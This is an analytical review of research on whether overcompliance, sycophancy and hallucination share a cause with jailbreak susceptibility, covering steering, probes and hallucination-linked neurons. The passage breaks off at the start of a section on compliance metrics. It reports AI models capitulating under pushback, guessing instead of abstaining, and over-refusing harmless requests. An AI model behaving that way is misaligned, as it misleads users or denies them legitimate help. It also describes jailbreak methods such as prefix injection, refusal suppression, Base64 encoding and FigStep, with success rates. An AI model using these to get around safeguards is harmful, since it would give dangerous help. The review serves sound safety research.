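# Whether jailbreak susceptibility and overcompliance share a common cause inside language models

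## Overcompliance, jailbreaks and what a common cause would mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. They often answer when they should not. Overcompliance means satisfying a request when doing so sacrifices truth, safety or integrity. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model give help it would otherwise refuse.

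Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *H-Neurons* that the same tendency lies behind jailbreak susceptibility and overcompliance. They had found a small set of neurons that predict false answers and also affect how readily a model goes along with bad requests. If they are right, a developer who makes a model less eager to answer bad questions also makes it harder to jailbreak, without having to foresee every new jailbreak.

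### Four requests to one model

Suppose that one assistant receives four messages, each modelled on a benchmark that Gao and colleagues used.

In the first, the user asks about a cat's feathers. An overcompliant model describes them, whereas one that resisted would point out that cats have none.

The second message contains a passage with an invented claim about Marie Curie, and the user asks for an answer based on it. Here overcompliance means repeating the invented claim. This behaviour is not clearly a fault, because the user asked for an answer from the passage, and someone who wants a summary of a novel or a contract needs the model to follow the text. In the benchmark, FaithEval, the answer that follows the passage counts as correct. Gao and colleagues treat this accuracy score as a rate of overcompliance, so a model that scores well on FaithEval counts as highly overcompliant in their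 analysis.

A user asks an ordinary factual question and the model answers correctly. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the model then switches to a wrong answer, it has overcomplied.

The last message is a request for help making a weapon, placed inside a jailbreak template, which is text designed to get past the model's safety training. The model overcomplies if it helps. Gao and colleagues paired 390 forbidden questions with such templates and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each reply contained harmful information.

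In all four cases the user wants an answer and the model supplies one, but resisting requires something different each time: knowing about cats, doubting a source, keeping to a correct answer, or recognising disguised harm. A model may fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and answer anyway. Only the second is a tendency to comply, and the two look identical in the transcript. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* that, for harmful requests, the claim that a model recognises the harm and answers to please the user remains a hypothesis until someone measures harm recognition separately.

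### Neighbouring terms

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Describing the cat's feathers would be one, and so would naming the maker of "volor pri octacap", a medicine that Gao and colleagues invented. Answering a question about something that does not exist as if it did is false acceptance. Not every hallucination is obviously compliance, since a model may have learned a wrong date.

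Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user against the model's better judgment. Researchers measure different parts of it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) separates deference (movement toward an opinion that the user has stated) from capitulation (abandoning an earlier answer under pressure). The "Are you sure?" exchange tests capitulation. Wang and colleagues count replies that contain excessive flattery or validation. A finding about flattery may not hold for capitulation.

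Refusal means declining to give the help the user asked for. It is a direct refusal when the request was harmful and made without disguise or added pressure, and an over-refusal when the request was harmless. Studies score borderline replies differently. The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counted a reply as compliance if it directly provided the information and as a refusal if it did not. Wang and colleagues count a reply with usable harmful help as compliance even when it includes warnings. Replies that ask what the user means are often scored as refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) object to this in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* and sort replies into six types, including clarification and limited, safe help.

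Researchers usually measure jailbreaking by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as producing harmful help. This rate describes the model under test, and a commercial product normally has more protection than the model alone. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

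*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) uses "overcompliance" in a second sense, for coding agents that keep editing a program when no change is warranted. This failure resembles the four above, but it appears over a series of edits, each of which may look reasonable.

### How training produces both answering and refusing

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Gao and colleagues stress that this objective rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. Developers then do instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies. Preference training usually follows and pushes the model toward replies that people rate highly. People sometimes rate agreement highly. *Your Wish Is My Commit* cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants trained on human feedback often revise correct answers after pushback,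 and that the preference data can reward them for it. The tests that developers use may also encourage guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) relays an argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring by accuracy alone makes a guess worth more than an admission of ignorance.

Safety training counters this readiness to answer by training models to refuse example harmful requests. Wang and colleagues start from the problem that a finite set of examples can't include every harmful request, so developers would like some more general trait that makes models refuse the unseen ones too.

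The best developmental evidence does not fit well with the idea that pre-training supplies the knowledge and preference training supplies the eagerness to comply. Huang and Cai studied 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 30 open model lineages. At each checkpoint they planted a moral verdict as the model's own earlier answer, then measured how much more often the model dropped it when a user disagreed than when a user made a neutral remark. In most lineages, both deference and capitulation were present before post-training, which covers all the stages after pre-training. Post-training then raised the amount of yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 percentage points in capitulation to a stated opinion. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, this capitulation rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when instruction-style text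 entered the late part of pre-training. The tendency to give way therefore seems to depend on what the training text contains, and it can start early. The study did not measure jailbreaks.

### Neurons, directions, probes and steering

A model is a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token in each layer. Each layer also contains a feedforward network made up of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number for each token, and a researcher can multiply that number by zero to silence the neuron, or by three to amplify it, without retraining the model.

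A direction is a pattern across the whole list of numbers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, set out the standard recipe for finding one. Take a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations x at the last token of each request in a given layer, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

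Steering means adding a multiple of this vector back into the activations while the model runs. With r̂ for the vector scaled to length one and m for the strength:

x′ = x + m · r̂

A positive m makes the model more likely to refuse, and a negative m makes it less likely to. Itai and colleagues credit Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

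The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets of requests, including accidental ones. If the harmful requests happen to be shorter, r will also reflect length. Itai and colleagues therefore built their pairs from shared templates, for instance pairing a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door with one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Directions from these pairs had larger effects on behaviour than directions from two separately gathered collections.

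Some researchers get their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that decomposes activations into many directions, each meant to represent one concept. They call these directions features and can steer with them as with any other direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer the model is generating is false. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to intervene, by silencing the neurons or steering along the direction, and see how the model's behaviour changes. However, pushing hard on a component may change behaviour that the component has little to do with in normal operation.

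### Three meanings of "common cause"

In the most literal sense, a common cause would be a shared component, either a set of neurons or a direction, that pushes the model toward answering both when it describes the cat's feathers and when it goes along with the jailbreak template. Gao and colleagues claim something like this for their neurons.

A shared training pressure is a weaker kind of common cause. For example, rewarding helpful replies could teach a model to play along with odd premises and, through different neurons, to be lenient with disguised harmful requests. Both failures would then come from the same training pressure but have separate mechanisms in the finished model.

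Overcompliance and jailbreak susceptibility may also be linked only by how often a model answers. False acceptance and attack success both rise when a model answers more requests of every kind. A model that refused every message would score perfectly on both measures, but this wouldn't mean that its developers had found the root cause of jailbreaking.

These readings make different predictions about what happens to jailbreaks, and to harmless requests, when someone reduces false acceptance.

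| If the common cause is | and a researcher weakens the component behind false acceptance in a finished model | and a developer retrains the model to accept fewer false premises | then harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| a shared component | attack success falls too | attack success falls too, provided that the retraining weakens the component | mostly still get answers |
| a shared training pressure | attack success stays where it was | attack success falls only if the retraining changes the pressure itself, such as a reward for agreeing | mostly still get answers |
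| a shared answer rate | attack success falls too | attack success falls too | meet more refusals |

Both readings can be true at once, since a model might well contain a component that sets how often it answers at all. The hypothesis would then be true but much less useful, because making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would also make it refuse more harmless requests, and an instruction to be cautious can already do that. Sharing also comes in degrees, so the question of whether there is one component or two may have no clear answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to harm share a dominant direction and then diverge in a model's final layers.

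The common cause could also be something other than eagerness to comply. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, suspect it is sensitivity to superficial features of the prompt, so that a model handles a bare question properly but goes wrong when the question is wrapped in an opinion or a role-play. They trained models to behave the same with and without the wrapping. Training on only jailbreak examples reduced sycophancy, and training on only sycophancy examples reduced jailbreaks. A shared tendency to comply would also predict these results. The question about the cat's feathers is evidence against wrapping as the full explanation, because it has no wrapping to remove.

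### What a test has to include

Interfering with almost any part of a network can change what it does, so researchers who silence a chosen set of neurons need to repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and those who steer a model need to test a random direction of the same length. Random vectors had no effect in Itai and colleagues' experiments, but when Wang and colleagues trained models while injecting a feature for sycophancy, injecting random features could improve refusal as much or more. Without that comparison, any gain in refusal would have looked like an effect of reducing sycophancy. An intervention can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model, since a model that only repeats itself gives no harmful help.

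The test also needs harmless requests to show which kind of change has occurred. A threshold shift makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, while better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests makes it refuse more harmful ones without refusing more harmless ones. The attack success rate alone cannot distinguish the two changes, because both lower it.

Threshold shifts seem easier to produce than changes in how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with various system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusal than under prompts that prioritized answering, while their ability to separate safe from unsafe requests changed much less, and in no consistent direction. (The three frontier models faced only 28 to 30 requests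 each, so the result rests mostly on smaller open models.) Interventions on activations can also shift the threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. Steering changed how readily the models said yes, with no significant change in how well they told good uses from bad. The questions had nothing to do with harm, but steering is also a main tool for studying refusal. When steering increases refusal, researchers should suspect a threshold shift until they have checked how the model responds to harmless requests.

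Finally, researchers should look for cases where one failure changes and the other does not. A drop in both failures is compatible with a shared component, a shared answer rate and, if the change came through training, a shared training pressure. A large drop in sycophancy with no change in jailbreak success is more informative because it counts against a shared component, though it does not rule out a shared training pressure.

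Such a result is informative only if the second measure could have changed. The model that Itai and colleagues steered already declined every harmful request in their test set, so adding the refusal direction could not have raised its refusal rate. The choice of harmful request matters too. A model that has become less accommodating may respond to a plain request exactly as before, yet refuse more often when the user adds flattery or appeals to trust. Wang and colleagues therefore measured refusal of the same harmful requests with and without added pressure. It also helps to test whether each behavior affects the other, since the effect can be stronger one way than the other. Itai and colleagues found that steering along the direction for harmful requests changed how the model handled ambiguous questions, but steering along the direction for ambiguous questions did not change how it handled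 harmful requests.

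## Theoretical reasons to expect one origin

The suspicion that jailbreaks exploit a model's readiness to help predates the search for neurons. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives it as half of the explanation for why safety training fails. Two arguments from 2025 start from hallucination instead, one about how developers grade answers and the other about the mathematics of attention.

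### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. Wei and colleagues called this failure competing objectives. In one of their attacks, prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening such as "Absolutely! Here's". The model writes the opening because the instruction looks harmless and training has penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer the harmful question. In another attack, refusal suppression, the prompt forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot", which leaves the model few ways to begin a refusal.

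Wei and colleagues tried prefix injection and refusal suppression on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Under prefix injection, GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests (seven), but only 6% (two) when the prefix was "Hello!". Under refusal suppression, it answered 25%, but none when the rules were reversed (for instance, to tell the model to consider apologizing). The wording therefore seems to matter, and not just the presence of extra instructions, although the counts in the prefix comparison are small. Claude v1.3 answered none of the requests under prefix injection and 16% under refusal suppression.

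Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned to read Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without seeing any examples of refusals to requests written in it. When the researchers encoded the harmful requests and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

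Only competing objectives give a reason to expect a link between jailbreak susceptibility and overcompliance. When a model answers a harmful Base64 request because it has not learned to recognise harm in that encoding, the request triggers no tendency to refuse that a tendency to comply could override. Reducing the tendency to comply would help only if it also made the model less likely to follow harmless encoded instructions, which is a threshold shift.

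The parallel is much closer for competing objectives. In the question about the cat's feathers, instruction following and fluent continuation both push the model to describe the feathers, while its knowledge of cats pushes it to correct the question. Training that strengthened the pull toward answering could plausibly worsen both jailbreak susceptibility and overcompliance. The two failures would then share a training pressure, but not necessarily a component inside the model. Part of the pull also has little to do with pleasing users, as even a model that had only been pre-trained would tend to continue after "Absolutely! Here's" because such text usually does.

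It is also hard to say which explanation accounts for a given jailbreak. The most effective single attack on GPT-4 combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 with restrictions on style and format, and succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either company's models, and they call their confirmation of both hypotheses indirect.

Later researchers kept the division and refined it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two classes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this division as a prominent hypothesis and tries to make it more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) provides newer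 evidence for mismatched generalization, reporting that attacks a model resisted separately could succeed in combination.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful text left unfinished for the model to complete, and its results may reflect both mechanisms. Safety training on some categories of unfinished text did not protect against most of the others, as mismatched generalization predicts. The paper also suggests that abrupt refusal conflicts with the pre-trained tendency to keep a text coherent, which is a case of competing objectives.

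The two classes of attack can also differ in how much harm they do. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks using ciphers or rare languages produced harmful answers that were less useful than the refusal rates would suggest, probably because the encoding degraded the answers. An experiment on overcompliance should therefore report the classes separately. If reducing overcompliance works by weakening the model's tendency to answer, it should protect against injected prefixes more than against ciphers, and an average over all attacks would hide this difference.

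### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a two-part explanation of hallucination. The part about pre-training involves missing knowledge and does not depend on any tendency to comply. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning that they match how often things are true.

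The part about post-training is closer to overcompliance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose that the model's best guess has probability p of being right. Then:

expected score for guessing = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

If a benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even a one-in-365 chance of naming someone's birthday. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

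Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is three points (the September 2025 version of the paper lists it as two, but its formula gives three). A guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

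The calculation shows what a good test-taker would do, but it does not show that grading caused any particular model's hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related objection, that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. More direct support comes from *KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Rewarding only correct answers made models more accurate, but they stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at high rates. Scoring correct answers at one point, abstentions at zero and mistakes at minus one was not a simple fix, because the training method consistently favoured abstention whenever a batch of answers to the same question contained only mistakes and abstentions.

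This argument may not extend to jailbreaks, because learning to answer is not quite the same as learning to comply. A model that has learned always to answer might also answer harmful questions, but the same habit can lead it to disobey the user. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, when following the instruction would have meant declining.

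A more serious obstacle is that developers grade harmful requests the other way round. Safety training rewards a model for refusing, or for giving whatever help is safe, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained by these two approaches. Under the expected-score calculation, a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart could get the best available score on both by guessing at every birthday and refusing every request for a weapon.

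The extension therefore needs a further premise, that training a model not to say "I don't know" also makes it less likely to say "I can't help with that". This would be true if both replies depended on a single internal tendency to decline, but whether such a tendency exists is the question in dispute.

Evidence about how models represent refusals gives the premise limited support. Refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to harm share a dominant direction, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around. The argument about guessing requires an effect from knowledge to safety, where transfer was weaker.

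Refusal training can fail to transfer even between two kinds of hallucination. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a Llama model trained to refuse questions that had produced one kind of false answer, while keeping its correct answers to other questions. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that produced another kind, in which its internal states varied with the subject of the question. Since refusal transfers so poorly between factual errors, there is little reason to assume that it would transfer to disguised harmful requests.

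Gao and colleagues trace the neurons they identified to pre-training, before developers start rewarding models for good answers. This timing also counts against the guessing incentive as the origin, though the incentive may still strengthen an existing tendency.

### Two failures written as optimization problems

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* that hallucinations and jailbreaks have the same mathematical structure, so a defence against either should help against the other. They worked with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

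In their account a jailbreak is a search for an input that makes a chosen harmful reply, y*, as probable as possible. Writing H̃ for the altered input, as the lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent its tokens, the attacker tries to minimize:

L_adv = −log p(y* | H̃)

Hallucination, for Jin and colleagues, is misdirected attention. In an attention layer each token gathers information from other tokens, and A_ij is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. The shares for each token add up to one. The hallucination loss is a sum over the m output tokens:

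L_hallu = Σ_i [ −log A_it + λ · Σ_(j≠t) log A_ij ]

Lowering the loss moves attention onto one target position, t, and away from the rest, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A model could concentrate its attention on a single token and still answer correctly, so the loss describes at most one way hallucinations might arise.

In their first proposition, similar loss convergence, Jin and colleagues conclude that the two losses approach the same limit. They assume that every non-target attention share is a fraction η_j of the target's share, and that every non-target output score is a fraction β_j of the target token's score. They also assume that the sums of both sets of fractions shrink to zero, and that λ shrinks to zero much faster than the β_j do.

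This result is weaker than it sounds, because two losses that both reach zero when their goals are met need not have anything else in common. As attention concentrates entirely on the target, A_it approaches 1 and its negative logarithm approaches zero. The jailbreak loss also approaches zero if the harmful reply becomes certain, but that requires the target's output score to grow large, a condition missing from the proposition. A loss for making the model recite a recipe would converge in the same way. The proof also assumes the equality it is supposed to establish, because it sets the difference between the losses to zero and solves for η_j.

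The other proposition concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters that loss fastest. According to Jin and colleagues, both gradients contain the term:

Δ_ij = A_ij · (W_Qᵀ W_K H_j − Σ_k A_ik W_Qᵀ W_K H_k) · W_V H_j

Here H_j is the embedding of token j, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The bracketed part describes how a change to token i would shift its attention toward or away from token j, and the last part is the information that token j contributes. The two losses multiply this term by different coefficients. Jin and colleagues argue that these coefficients become similar when λ is much larger than 1, but the convergence result requires λ close to zero, so the two propositions do not hold for the same version of the loss.

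Even if the algebra were sound, the common term would be weak evidence for a common cause. It comes from applying the chain rule to an attention layer, and it appears in the gradient of any goal that depends on the layer's output, including harmless goals. The coefficients distinguish a jailbreak from other goals. The shared term therefore shows that the two processes run through the same architecture, which is true of everything the model does.

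The accompanying experiment used 50 commonsense questions and two models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, each with about seven billion parameters. Jin and colleagues switched off the image input and optimized each loss for 80 steps, starting the jailbreak from a string of 20 exclamation marks. Both losses fell steadily. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was above 0.93 for every value of λ they tried, where 1 would mean identical directions. Unrelated directions in so large a space would normally have a similarity near zero. But both gradients came from the same model, and Jin and colleagues report no comparison with the gradient for an unrelated target, such as the soup recipe. If that gradient were just as similar, the result would reflect the architecture. A much lower similarity would suggest a specific relationship between hallucination and jailbreaking, at least as these losses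 define them.

### Exchanging the defences

The practical results deserve more weight than the propositions. Jin and colleagues tested two methods for reducing hallucination, OPERA and VCD, and two prompts for resisting jailbreaks, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, on both problems. They describe OPERA and VCD as reallocating attention. They tested hallucination with HallusionBench, a set of factual questions about images, and jailbreak resistance with FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request inside a picture.

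| Method | Designed against | Correct on HallusionBench: LLaVA-1.5 | Correct on HallusionBench: MiniGPT-4 | FigStep success: LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep success: MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | hallucination | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | hallucination | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | jailbreaks | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
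| AdaShield-Static | jailbreaks | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

Each defence also helped considerably with the problem it was not designed for. On both models, the hallucination methods OPERA and VCD reduced attack success more than Goal Prioritization, a jailbreak defence, did. The pattern held on a second hallucination benchmark, where the jailbreak defence prompts raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 15 percentage points, and under a second attack, where the hallucination methods cut attack success by 40 to 49 points.

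A general increase in refusals does not easily explain these results, because a model that declined more questions would not answer more of them correctly. Damage to the model would probably have lowered its accuracy. But Jin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the defended models may have refused more harmless requests that resembled the attacks.

The exchange has more ordinary explanations. The Goal Prioritization prompt includes an instruction to write out thoughts before answering, and AdaShield-Static includes one to examine the image carefully. Either instruction might improve answers about pictures without any connection to jailbreaks. A fair control would keep these instructions and remove everything about safety. In the other direction, FigStep works only if the model reads the request in the picture and acts on it, so a method that changes how the model handles images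 may disrupt that step. The link would then lie in image processing and might be absent from text models.

### A text model with the opposite result

Inspired by this work, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues looked for the same relationship in text models in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025). They found that reducing hallucination made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe. They trained a small add-on to the model on false answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, extracted a hallucination direction from the add-on, and steered the model the opposite way. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 74.8% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 66.5% on StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests. A weaker setting raised accuracy only to 15.6% and kept harmful answers below 3% on both sets.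 Two existing methods for improving truthfulness, ITI and TruthX, also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlapping attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. Some heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, and interfering with 20 of them made the model answer more harmful requests. If they are right, hallucination and refusal share components, and weakening one of these would reduce both false answers and refusals. The compliance hypothesis instead predicts that weakening a shared component would reduce false answers but increase refusals.

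This evidence also has weaknesses. The harmful requests in the printed examples are undisguised, so the experiment tested direct refusal and provides little evidence about jailbreak templates. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report steering with a random direction as a control. Some steered replies also open with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to help", which suggests that the steering damaged the model. No model in either study is newer than 2024, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to current text models.

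The two papers may disagree partly because they count different things as a cure for hallucination. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as a false answer from a model that has access to the right one, and they want to make models truthful while suppressing as little information as possible. A model improves by this standard when it states more of what it knows, so it might also refuse less. False acceptance needs a different remedy, because a model asked about the medicine that Gao and colleagues invented has no correct fact to retrieve and has to say that it knows of no such drug. Steering a model toward that reply could affect its refusals quite differently.

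## Scaling hallucination-linked neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for a common cause by intervening on trained text models. They searched six open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families for neurons whose activity predicts false answers to trivia questions, which they called H-Neurons. They then multiplied these neurons' activations by different factors and measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave in to users who doubted their answers, and complied with jailbreaks.

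### Collecting reliably right and reliably wrong answers

The search began with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the model, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. They kept a question if all ten answers were right, or if all ten were wrong and none admitted ignorance. This left 1,000 questions the model consistently got right and 1,000 it consistently got wrong.

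One wrong answer might be chance, whereas ten out of ten suggests something more stable. But the filter also limits what can be inferred about the neurons, because the model answered every question in both groups. The data contain no cases in which it lacked the answer and said so. A classifier trained on this contrast can use anything that separates wrong answers from right ones, which could be a tendency to answer, low confidence, or a sign that the subject is obscure. Isolating the tendency to answer would have required comparing unknown questions that the model answered with unknown questions that it declined. The evidence for calling these neurons compliance neurons therefore comes from the scaling experiments, not from the way Gao and colleagues found them.

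They next had GPT-4o mark the words in each answer that carried the factual claim, such as "Lyon" in "The answer is Lyon". The other words are much the same whether the answer is true or false, so including them would have weakened the signal.

### Measuring what one neuron contributes

The output of a feedforward network is a sum with one term for each neuron. A neuron can have a high activation and still add very little, because the model multiplies the activation by a set of output weights that may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the size of each neuron's term. For neuron j at token t, with activation z and output weights w, the term is:

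h_j,t = z_j,t · w_j

With h_t for the sum of all these terms, and double bars for the length of a vector, the neuron's contribution is:

CETT_j,t = ‖h_j,t‖ / ‖h_t‖

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues introduced the ratio in *ReLU² Wins* (2024), where they wanted to save computation by skipping neurons that add little. They used it to measure how much of a layer's output they would lose by skipping many neurons at once. In Llama 2 7B, leaving out the weakest 70% of neurons gave a ratio of only about 0.2. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time.

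They describe the ratio as the fraction of the information at a token that comes from the neuron. This is a little loose because the terms are vectors and can cancel. If a layer had just two neurons, with terms of length 10 and 8 pointing in opposite directions, the output would have length 2 and the neurons would score 500% and 400%. The ratio also ignores direction, so it can't show whether a neuron pushes the model toward answering or declining.

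For each answer, Gao and colleagues averaged a neuron's contribution over the words that carried the claim, and separately over the rest.

### Choosing the neurons

The averages became the input to a probe, in this case a logistic regression. It gives every neuron a weight θ, multiplies each contribution x by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

Pr(hallucination) = σ(θ_1·x_1 + θ_2·x_2 + … + θ_D·x_D)

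Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and D is the number of neurons in the model.

Only the answer words of false answers counted as positive examples. The negative examples were the answer words of true answers and the remaining words of both kinds. This arrangement penalizes neurons that are active during any factual claim, and also neurons that are active throughout a reply. (The printed formula for the labels has true and false answers the wrong way round. The surrounding text, and the use of the output as a probability of hallucination, indicate a misprint.)

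D is very large. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of these neurons, far more than the number of training questions, so many different sets of weights could fit the data. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty, known as L1 regularization, to the usual measure of error:

loss = prediction error + λ · (|θ_1| + |θ_2| + … + |θ_D|)

Every non-zero weight adds to the loss, so training sets most weights to exactly zero. The researchers kept the neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions are associated with false answers. These typically made up less than 0.1% of all neurons, or fewer than 350 in a model the size of Gemma 3 4B.

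A larger λ selects fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the best combined score for the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The procedure therefore favours neurons whose suppression preserves trivia accuracy. This is sensible if the aim is a usable intervention, but it means that good TriviaQA scores after suppression are not independent evidence that suppression is harmless.

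### How well the neurons predict false answers

The researchers tested the probe on single answers, which are noisier than the filtered training data. They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people had asked a search engine) and BioASQ (biomedical questions), as well as questions about invented things. They also compared the selected neurons with randomly chosen ones.

The selected neurons generally predicted false answers, including in subjects on which Gao and colleagues had not trained the probe. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the search, reports that accuracy in the original study exceeded the baseline by about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open for a model outside the Gemma family. Gaps of this size make the neurons useful for detecting false answers, but far from reliable.

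Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. The probe's accuracy for this model on invented entities was 43.1%, which is below chance if true and false cases are equally common. Of the four kinds of question, this is the one where hallucination looks most like overcompliance, because there is no fact for the model to recall incorrectly. The neurons that predicted wrong trivia answers in Llama-3.1-8B therefore did not reliably predict false acceptance. This is some evidence against the view that the neurons represent a general willingness to answer, although it comes from one model, and how well neurons predict a behavior can differ from how much they control it.

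### Multiplying the activations

To find out whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α while the model ran:

z_j,t → α · z_j,t, with α between 0 and 3

At α = 0 the neuron adds nothing, at α = 1 the model is unchanged, and at α = 3 the neuron's term is three times as long. The researchers also wanted the neuron's contribution, as measured by CETT, to rise in proportion to α. Scaling the term doesn't guarantee this, because the term is also part of the total in CETT's denominator.

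Suppose a layer's output has length 100 at some token and one neuron's term has length 2, so its contribution is 2%. Setting α = 0 removes the term, so the contribution is zero and the output's length is between 98 and 102, depending on the term's direction relative to the rest of the output. Setting α = 3 increases the term's length to 6. This adds two copies of the original term to the output, so the output's length is between 96 and 104, and the contribution is between about 5.8% (6/104) and 6.3% (6/96). Exact proportionality would give 6%. The approximation works because a single neuron barely changes the output's length.

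Gao and colleagues derive this for one neuron, but in the experiments they scaled all the selected neurons together. Suppose ten of them are in the same layer, each contributes 2% of the layer's output, and all ten point in the same direction as that output. Together they account for 20 of the 100 units. Tripling them adds 40 units, so each now contributes 6/140, or 4.3%, and the whole output is 40% longer than what later layers would normally receive from that token. Perfect alignment is an extreme case, but it shows how small changes to individual neurons can add up to a large one. Changing an early layer also alters the input to every later layer, including the activations of any H-Neurons there. So α controls the whole set's contribution less reliably than a single neuron's, and behaviour may not change linearly with α.

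### What counted as compliance

Gao and colleagues defined a compliance rate for each of four benchmarks.

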